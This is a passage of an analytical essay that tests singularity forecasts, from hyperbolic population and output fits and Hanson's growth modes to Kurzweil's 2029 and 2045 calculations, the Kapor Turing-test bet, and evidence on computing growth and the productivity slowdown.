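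The Russian physicist Alexander Panov and the historian Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to milestones in evolution and history, as Kurzweil did in his own way. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives formulas for two such lists, which include the beginning of life, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. The number of milestones per year in year t is 2.054/(2029 − t) for one list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for the other, so the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time remaining. For 2026, the first formula gives a new milestone every year and a half, and the second gives one every six months. It is hard to say whether this happened, because no rule determines which events count as milestones.

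Bellina and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating milestones and population as the same process. The number of people follows a hyperbola in the population formula, but in the milestone formulas only the rate does, so the total rises much more slowly. The 2029 formula gives just nine or ten milestones between 1929 and 2028. The two series therefore don't confirm each other, even though both seem to point to the late 2020s. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen derived another date, around 2040, and expected the web to become a "global brain" at about that time.

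### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson questioned whether history follows a hyperbola. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In a revision from May 2000, the best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, while a sum of four exponentials missed by 1.8%. The closer fit was to be expected, because the sum of exponentials has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

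Hanson preferred a version with three modes, in which a setting controls how abruptly each one gives way to the next.

| Mode | Begins to dominate | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The late date for industry comes from a slow transition. Output was doubling about every 15 years around 2000, and the model implied that the doubling time would shorten towards six years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so growth has slowed when this version of the model implied it would speed up.

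An exponential never reaches infinity, so Hanson needed another way to get a date. He assumed that the next growth mode would resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows before it arrives and how much faster the economy grows once it does. The four-exponential version gave 2032 or 2066, as well as 1963, which had already passed, while the preferred version gave only 1976 and 1996. The preferred version put the next doubling time at about two weeks, whereas *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had estimated between one month and four years. Such unstable estimates are unsurprising with only three or four past transitions to learn from, and in the final version Hanson (2000) said that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

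Growth modes remain a serious alternative to the hyperbola because they explain the same acceleration without implying that growth must keep accelerating. Steady growth could last for centuries, or something new could end it next year. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as beyond dispute that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new mode caused the change.

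### Old data, recent points and infinity

Much of the apparent regularity in these curves depends on estimates rather than counts. China and Rome held censuses, but the figures for most other ancient societies are educated guesses. Roodman quotes a standard source of historical population figures, whose compilers say they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people for the year 0, while Johansen and Sornette cite a figure of 300 million. The equation typically came within 7% of the estimates von Foerster's team used, so their early estimates must have been far below the modern one.

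Johansen and Sornette also acknowledge that statisticians used some kind of regression to produce all the population series for past centuries. A curve fitted to such a series may partly recover the curve used to fill its gaps. The world output figures are not independent evidence, because the economic historian Brad DeLong calculated them from population for most of the two thousand years they cover. This makes it less remarkable than Johansen and Sornette thought that population and output pointed to the same date.

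The date depends heavily on the most recent points, which are reliable. If population grows from n to n + 1 billion in T years, a hyperbola through those two points reaches infinity n × T years after the second. Population took 33 years to grow from 2 billion to 3 billion, which it reached in 1960, so the curve would reach infinity 66 years later, in 2026.

| Population reached | Years for the last billion | Date of infinity |
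|---|---|---|
| 2 billion in 1927 | 123 | 2050 |
| 3 billion in 1960 | 33 | 2026 |
| 4 billion in 1974 | 14 | 2016 |
| 5 billion in 1987 | 13 | 2039 |
| 6 billion in 1999 | 12 | 2059 |
| 7 billion in 2011 | 12 | 2083 |
| 8 billion in 2022 | 11 | 2099 |

In 1960, data on the latest billion people added were enough on their own to give von Foerster's year. The date calculated this way moved 83 years later in the 48 years after 1974, so infinity is now further away than it was then. The published error ranges don't cover the risk that growth will stop following a hyperbola. They measure only the uncertainty about when the curve reaches infinity if growth continues to follow it.

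These authors interpret the infinity in different ways. Johansen and Sornette take it to mark an abrupt change of regime, as when water boils. In nature, friction smooths out such abrupt changes, so they took the slowdown after 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. They suggested it might lead to ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets. They did not mention AI. Their argument is hard to test because both acceleration and deceleration would support it.

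Roodman and Bellina's team point instead to the mathematics, which assumes that growth feeds back instantly, in infinitely many tiny steps, whereas people need time to adopt an invention. In Roodman's example, an economy has four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology), which all start at 1, as does output. Each generation, every input grows by the amount of the previous output, so all four double in the first generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the inputs rise to 6 and output to 36, and in the one after that output reaches 1,764. Output grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every step. Delays matter most close to the final date, where the formula requires doublings within months or days, so the exact year is the least trustworthy part of the forecast.

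A collapse is also possible. When Roodman added exhaustible natural resources to his model, output shot up and then crashed. He took the infinities as evidence that long-run growth is unstable, but did not think they showed which way it would go.

### Did the trend end in 1960, and could AI restart it?

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed an explanation for the break in his 2019 essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. For most of history, a richer world fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made the world richer still. This loop broke around 1960 because people who became richer stopped having more children. Wealth kept growing, but it no longer produced researchers at an accelerating rate. On this account, von Foerster's curve described a real process, and his predicted date was wrong because that process stopped.

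Roodman was less sure that the slowdown is permanent. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he thought the present one could be a century-long pause. He considered AI the most plausible cause of an explosion, if one comes.

Alexander raised the same possibility himself. If money can buy AI systems that do research, more output again means more researchers, without more births. Solomonoff's 1985 equation had already described such a loop, in which growth depended on the square of the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, reached a similar conclusion from standard economic models. If machines can replace workers very effectively, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. In that case, these models typically predict explosive growth, which Davidson defined as more than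 30% a year.

The main objection is that this result depends on a narrow condition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that growth eventually tapers off if returns to added inputs diminish even slightly, and that only increasing returns send output to infinity. Roodman found that explosion was the usual outcome under a broad range of assumptions, even when new ideas became harder to find. Both describe how equations behave. Their disagreement depends on how much more research twice as many researchers would produce, and we can't learn that about machines from population history.

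Even if AI restores the loop, the old curve cannot give the date. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, worked through an example in which AI takes over its own design once it matches human engineers. If the brain is 100 times as powerful as the best computers and computing power doubles every 18 months, computers match the brain in ten years and the model reaches infinity about two years later, around 2032. But the estimates of the brain's power that he cites differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, and each factor of ten moves the date by five years. On the lowest estimate, computers had already passed the brain by 2020, while on the highest, the model reaches infinity around 2062. If an AI's ability to improve itself rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, his equations never reach infinity.

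## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil derived both dates from a forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy. He estimated that this sum would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2020, and allowed about ten more years for the software, which gave him 2029. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the computers made in that year alone would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Neither calculation uses his charts of milestones in evolution and history, though these drew much of the criticism.

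### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He also argued that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed a given sum bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

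Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to progress in general, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Steady doubling gives roughly 14,800 years, but he expected the doubling time to shrink, so his figure is reasonable on his assumptions. He also expected a century's worth of progress in 25 years, whereas steady doubling gives only 67 years' worth. But he gave no unit of progress, so nobody can check either figure against events.

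Computing does have a unit, and here the essay contains a proper model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. That gives ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending, N, grow exponentially too, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of V grows exponentially. (The general formula he printed at this point has t² in the exponent, which is slower, but the formula he fitted to the data has the right form.) In calculations per second, or cps, the fitted formula is

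cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2025 and 8 months in 2045. Like an ordinary exponential, it gives no date until someone chooses a level for it to reach.

### The calculation for 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, chose the level by comparing computers with brains. He used three estimates of a brain's computing power:

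- Moravec's work on the retina gave 10¹⁴ cps.
- The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts needed about 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The brain regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of its neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that makes 10¹⁵.

He adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The three estimates agree fairly well, but all of them scale up from regions that handle the senses or movement and assume that the rest of the brain needs a similar amount of computing for its size.

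Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of the whole human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps), or 10¹⁶ cps for each of ten billion people. He expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, so he multiplied the computing that $1,000 would buy by a billion.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
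| Computing added in a year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 billion |

The arithmetic holds, but the prices in the first row don't lie on a smooth curve. In the book's basic projection, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps by 2025 and 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, so computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, it would have to double about every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps, which assumes specialized chips and the use of idle computers across the internet. From there, doubling every eight months is enough, so the 2045 date makes sense only on the higher series. In the same chapter, he also wrote that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains "by 2050", and his 2001 essay put that moment around 2049.

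Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s the machines added each year would already match humanity in raw computing. He declined to call this the singularity because it would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He thought a billionfold increase would qualify, so he chose 2045. He gave no reason why a thousandfold or millionfold increase would fall short. He also treated a billion times the computing as a billion times the intelligence, but two programs can use the same amount of computing and differ enormously in what they achieve.

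### How far the date moves

The date depends heavily on the chosen multiple, as the formula in the 2001 essay shows. The table uses the book's figures of 10²⁶ calculations per second for humanity and spending of a trillion dollars a year.

| Computing added in a year, relative to all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
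| A trillion times | 2055 |

Anyone who accepts the whole method can therefore still place the singularity anywhere across about three decades.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power matters less. He calculated that if it were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A millionfold underestimate would delay it by 15 years, and a billionfold one by 21. A thousandfold error is realistic, because his own upper estimate, for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's mind, was 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which would put the date at about 2053. Spending matters even less, since by the 2040s a tenfold difference shifts the date on his curve by little more than two years.

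These errors shift the date so little only because he expected computing to improve extremely fast. If computing power per dollar doubled at a constant rate of once a year, a thousandfold error would shift the date by ten years. If it doubled every two years, the shift would be twenty years. The forecast is more sensitive to a modest slowdown in hardware progress than to large errors about the brain. Going from 10¹⁶ cps per $1,000 in 2025 to 10²⁶ by 2045 takes about 33 doublings, or one every seven months. With a constant doubling time of one year, the date becomes 2058. With 18 months it becomes 2075, and with two years 2091.

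### What $1,000 bought in 2025

The first hardware forecast can already be tested. The book's chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025, though Kurzweil thought specialized chips and idle internet capacity could bring that forward to around 2020.

The result depends on what counts as a calculation, and Kurzweil defined the term loosely. In a note, he conceded that Moravec's instructions and his own calculations were slightly different, but thought them close enough for rough estimates. In the earlier essay, he specified that his figures from 2000 onwards referred to the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this choice alone brought the result forward by about six years.

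Graphics cards are a fair comparison because they do the kind of calculation Kurzweil had in mind. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 in January 2025 at $999. Nvidia rates it at about 56 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, the usual precision for graphics. The advertised peak is about 1,800 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which are very coarse but adequate for running many neural networks. That peak assumes the card can skip many multiplications by zero.

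| Unit of calculation | Operations per second for $999 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ | Delay at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operation | 5.6 × 10¹³ | About 180 times | 7.5 years |
| 4-bit operation, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | About 5.5 times | 2.5 years |

Kurzweil's forecast was therefore too early on either count, though only slightly on the more generous one. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap a little, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth roughly $1,700 twenty years later. But a graphics card also needs a computer to run it, which adds to the price, and the 4-bit figure includes a gain from using fewer bits per number. Chip designers can't repeat that gain for long because few bits are left to remove.

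His forecast for memory was less accurate. He estimated that a person's working knowledge takes up 10¹³ bits, and expected $1,000 to buy that much fast memory by about 2018. That works out to about 80 cents a gigabyte, but ordinary computer memory cost several dollars a gigabyte that year.

### The software for 2029

Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, mainly because researchers would first have to learn how the brain works.

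Kurzweil also based his argument for that decade on extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's forecasts, quotes his claim that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. Databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and he thought working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He therefore expected that by the end of the 2020s, scientists would understand enough of the brain to copy its methods, and computers would pass the Turing test.

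Kurzweil could point to some successes in modelling the brain. Watts had written software that could pick out one speaker from background noise, modelled on how the brain processes sound. Another group removed parts of a simulated cerebellum and got results like those from rabbits with damaged cerebellums. At the University of Southern California, Ted Berger's team had built a chip that modelled part of the rat hippocampus, which is vital for memory. But Kurzweil also reported that researchers had only preliminary models of two visual areas, with 36 still to model, and that they understood the cerebral cortex least of all.

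Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the task was manageable. After compression, the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word, and only about half of that describes the brain. This is a good argument that the brain's initial design is compact, but it is little help in estimating how long people will need to work the design out. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain in a living body, not a description of the finished one. Kurzweil estimated that a mature brain holds about a billion times more information than the genome, acquired through contact with the world.

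The neuroscientist David Linden made a more basic objection, that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding it. Linden thought the data might be growing exponentially while understanding grew only linearly. Similarly, in genetics, sequencing had become vastly cheaper while knowledge of what the genes do advanced slowly.

Linden's objection is strong against the brain-scanning route, but the AI of the 2020s came mostly by another route that Kurzweil had also described. In 2001 he proposed training massive neural networks to understand language and then having them read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the 2010s. Large language models learn from text in much this way, and their builders didn't need a map of the brain. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) described his brain-scanning analysis as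 "along the lines of an existence proof" and said that such research had contributed little to AI until recently. The 2029 date could therefore turn out right even though the argument he developed at greatest length was wrong.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses a charity to receive the proceeds. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

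Alan Turing left many details of his test open, including how long it should last. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) specifies them. Each of three judges exchanges text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours on each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. The human candidates must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines, and the judges must not know them. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they choose together picks the judges and the human candidates.

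The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition makes this a much harder test than most. A machine that all three judges took for a slightly odd person could meet the first condition and still fail, because it must also seem at least as human as most of the real people. Judges also have two hours, which is enough time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

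Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Either man can call for an earlier session if he raises the money for it. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the organizers of a much shorter contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. He talked to the chatbot himself, found it lacking, and published the conversation, predicting a long period of dubious claims. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have put his chance of winning at 85%. A separate Metaculus question about a long, adversarial Turing test had a median forecast of April 2029.

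He has predicted more for 2029 than winning the bet would establish. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical discussion of his forecasts, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That would include many tasks that a judge cannot test by text message, such as repairing a roof.

### Knees and ceilings

Kurzweil liked to describe progress as nearly flat until "the knee of the curve", where it turns almost straight up. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis both objected, correctly, that an exponential has no knee. In his 2006 response, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but said that its effect on people changes. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million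 to 80 million, the growth rate was the same but the consequences were far greater.

This reply is sensible, and the 2045 calculation doesn't need a knee anyway. But the question then becomes at what level growth is transformative, which can't be determined from the curve.

Modis also argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows an S-curve. If so, a quantity that has reached what Kurzweil called the knee will grow by only about another factor of 100 before levelling off, far short of a billionfold expansion.

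Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when one levels off, a new one takes over, so progress across the series stays exponential. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. He also calculated the physical limits of computing, and estimated in the book that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² cps without producing much heat, which is 10¹⁶ times his figure for the whole human race.

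Physics therefore leaves ample room for computing to improve, but it does not determine how quickly engineers will use that room. One S-curve has followed another several times in computing, which is decent evidence that it can happen again but weaker evidence that the next one will arrive on time. In the mid-2020s chipmakers were still getting their gains from silicon transistors, with more of them working in parallel, and nanotubes had not replaced them. Modis had no better way of knowing where the ceiling was because, as Sandberg and colleagues explained, early data on an S-curve barely constrain its height.

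### Milestones that always lead to the present

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots events such as the origin of life, the wheel and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

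The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked events to fit the line. Kurzweil answered with a chart that combined 15 lists of key events from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, *Encyclopædia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Those events also lie roughly on a line. The chart is a good answer to Myers's objection, but the lists are still biased, because their compilers all lived at about the same time, knew far more about recent centuries than the distant past, and cared most about the path that led to people like themselves.

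A historian can produce such a line just by remembering the recent past in finer detail. If the historian lists events from 8,100, 2,700, 900, 300 and 100 years ago, each gap is two-thirds of the age of the earlier event, so the points form a perfectly straight line. Someone who chose events the same way in 1800 would have drawn the same line, leading to 1800.

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Drum, who accepted most of Kurzweil's argument about AI, extended the line to the previous month and found that it implied a major invention about once a week by then. Kurzweil replied by email that such a plot can't be extended, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. He said the plot was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

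Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, took the point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity arriving then, as would a chart drawn when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared. Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

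Kurzweil was right about the rule, but it means his chart isn't evidence that anything is near. Kelly was wrong to describe the line as exponential growth. When the gap between successive milestones is proportional to the time before the present, the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity on the day the chart ends. Panov and Korotayev's formulas have the same shape, but their final date came from fitting the data, while Kurzweil's came from his choice of axis.

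In 2021 Modis tested the trend by counting recent milestones. He wrote that an exponential trend should have produced about five in the previous twenty years, each comparable to the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he found none. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that paradigm shifts took only a few years and that this time was halving every decade. If "a few" means three, about 14 should have occurred by 2021, even more than Modis's figure.

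Modis's count damages the claim that milestones are arriving ever faster, but it is less decisive than it looks. People often recognize a milestone only decades later, and Modis was writing before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A more generous judge might also have counted smartphones or gene editing. His count depends on such choices as much as Kurzweil's charts do. None of this bears on the price of computing, the only part of the argument that anyone can measure properly.

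### The same dates with a smaller multiple

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil still expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045. The subtitle changed from *When Humans Transcend Biology* in the 2005 book to *When We Merge with AI*.

Kurzweil's figure for the size of the expansion has varied more than his date. In different passages of the 2005 book, he described the singularity as multiplying human intelligence by trillions and by a billion. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the billionfold version, again with the date 2045. In a 2024 *Observer* interview about the new book, he said that "we are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045". If all these figures measure the same thing, the threshold has fallen at least a thousandfold while the date has not changed. Under his 2001 formula, lowering the threshold from a billion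 to a million should have made the singularity about seven years earlier.

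## Was change accelerating in the 2010s?

Computing improved very quickly in the 2010s, and the amount of computation used to train AI models grew much faster than the performance of the chips. US economic growth did not speed up. Output per hour grew much more slowly than its average for most of the twentieth century, even though the country employed far more researchers. People who argued that change in general was accelerating mostly assumed that everything else was following the same trend as computing.

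Kurzweil's theory made a testable economic prediction. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he held that incomes rise mainly because workers become more productive, and that they become more productive mainly through technical improvement. If technical improvement accelerates, the growth rate of incomes should rise as the singularity approaches.

### How fast computing grew

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated the capacity of the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007. The Technium converted the paper's three fastest growth rates into doubling times.

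| Capacity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months |
| Broadcasting | 6% | About 12 years |

These averages show that computing grew fast, but not that its growth was speeding up. The growth was also slightly slower than Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implied. His 2001 formula implied that computing power per dollar would double about every 15 months over the same period, and total capacity should have grown faster still, because the world was also spending more on computers. The comparison is imperfect because the 58% figure covers only general-purpose machines, not graphics chips.

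In 2007 all those machines together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Mother Jones (2011) quoted Hilbert and López, who described this as roughly comparable to the nerve impulses of one human brain, at most 10¹⁷ per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimated, the machines matched 640 human brains.

Finding out whether progress was speeding up takes longer records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and on the cost of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and fitted this curve, where y is performance and t is time:

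log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling times shrink and performance reaches infinity at a definite date. λ was clearly negative in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time.

This is the best statistical evidence for acceleration, but it doesn't show that computing was still accelerating in 2011. A curve made of two exponentials, a slow one followed by a faster one, fitted about as well. It scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but the margins were too small to be conclusive. If that curve is right, the growth rate rose once and then stayed constant. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier found such a break around the Second World War. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four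 series. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to use.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) described a far steeper trend, in which the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

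Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. Computing that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. Even if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the cost of the largest experiment rises about eightfold a year, from $10 million to more than $300 billion in five years.

The trend did slow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, some 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. That is a doubling about every eight months. At the old rate, the increase over the same period would have been more than 100 million times. Even the slower growth was expensive. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion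 on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that.

Supercomputer progress slowed too. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reported that the speed of the fastest machine had grown 82% a year since 2007, and expected it to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2017. No machine reached that speed until 2022. His forecast was too early partly because his figure for the 2015 record was ten times too high. By November 2025 the record was 1.8 × 10¹⁸, a growth rate of about 47% a year over the decade.

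### The second half of the chessboard

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known case that computing was about to transform the whole economy. Their book *The Second Machine Age* (2014) borrows Kurzweil's image of a chessboard. In an old story, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the ruler owes about 4 billion grains, the harvest of a large field. The full board would take 18 quintillion, far more than the world has ever grown.

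Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted doublings from 1958, when US government statisticians first listed information technology as a separate kind of investment. At one doubling every 18 months, 32 doublings take 48 years, so computing entered the second half of the chessboard in 2006. They thought this explained why self-driving cars and other products that had recently seemed impossible were suddenly appearing.

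The year 2006 depends on the starting point and the doubling time. Counting from 1946, when the US Army unveiled the early computer ENIAC, gives 1994 with the same doubling time. Counting from 1958 with a doubling every two years gives 2022. The halfway point of the board is also not special, because every square holds exactly one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. The image does fairly illustrate that later doublings have larger effects than earlier ones, which is also the point Kurzweil makes in defending his "knee of the curve".

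Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, spread the related phrase "exponential technologies". In *Abundance* (2012), he and the journalist Steven Kotler argued that once a field becomes an information technology, it follows the same steep curve. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes their claim that almost every component of medicine was already an information technology and "therefore on an exponential trajectory". Brynjolfsson and McAfee made a similar distinction, explaining that batteries had lagged because they are "chemical devices, not digital ones".

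Exponential improvement is common, even outside computing. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute compared the costs of 62 technologies and found, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, that progress was fairly predictable in many industries. But exponential improvement isn't always fast enough to look like a revolution. A cost that falls by 3% a year takes about 23 years to halve. By Nordhaus's estimate, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, so it halved about every 11 months.

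The same study doesn't settle the cause, because Moore's law and Wright's law fitted past data equally well, according to MIT News. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as makers gain experience. If Wright's law is the right explanation, an industry's costs fall steeply because it keeps multiplying its output, not because it goes digital.

The effect of progress in computing on total output also depends on how much people spend on computing. Computers made up about 2% of US consumer spending in 2000, and their prices were falling by about 10% a year relative to other goods, which added only around 0.2 percentage points a year to consumption growth. For cheap computing to speed up the whole economy, people and firms would have to spend a rising share of their money on it.

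### A slowdown in productivity

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that the most important inventions were already in the past. His paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) gives these growth rates for US output per hour of work:

| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.33% |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38% |
| 1996–2004 | 2.46% |
| 2004–2012 | 1.33% |

Gordon attributed the long early boom to electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and a few other inventions, whose effects took until about 1970 to spread. Many of these gains can happen only once, such as those from replacing a city's horses with cars. Computers and the internet produced a second boom, but it lasted only eight years. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he found the same pattern in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra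 labour and capital don't explain. It averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

He asked readers whether they would rather have running water, indoor toilets and all the electronics of 2002, or everything invented since 2002 but no running water. Almost everyone chooses the first. The choice illustrates how much older inventions matter, though it compares one decade of inventions with the whole history of plumbing.

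Gordon's figures are strong evidence that acceleration had not reached the US economy by the early 2010s, but weaker evidence about what would follow. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accepted the slowdown but thought the gains were delayed, as they had been with electric motors. Factories began using electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity did not rise much until about 30 years later, when managers had redesigned the buildings around them. Computers would also have seemed unimportant to an economist who judged them by productivity in 1994, just before the second boom.

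Others argued that the statistics were wrong. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought that official figures missed a surge in Silicon Valley's productivity because many of its products are free or improve too fast for price indexes to track. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and that any hidden benefit to them would show up in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases of the technology came to about 2.5% of the economy. He calculated that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound, the official figure for overall growth would be 0.025 percentage points too low.

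That figure is wrong, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. Nordhaus also miscalculated in his separate estimate for free internet services. He assumed that each of 245 million adults spends half an hour a day on personal internet use, worth $9 an hour more than what it replaced. He valued this at $135 billion a year, but those assumptions give about $400 billion, which would add roughly 0.11 points a year to growth if it built up over 20 years. Together, the corrected figures could explain about a third of the slowdown after 2004, but only if all the missing growth began after that date. So Nordhaus was right that measurement error can't account for most of the slowdown, but he understated how much it might explain.

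### More researchers for the same progress

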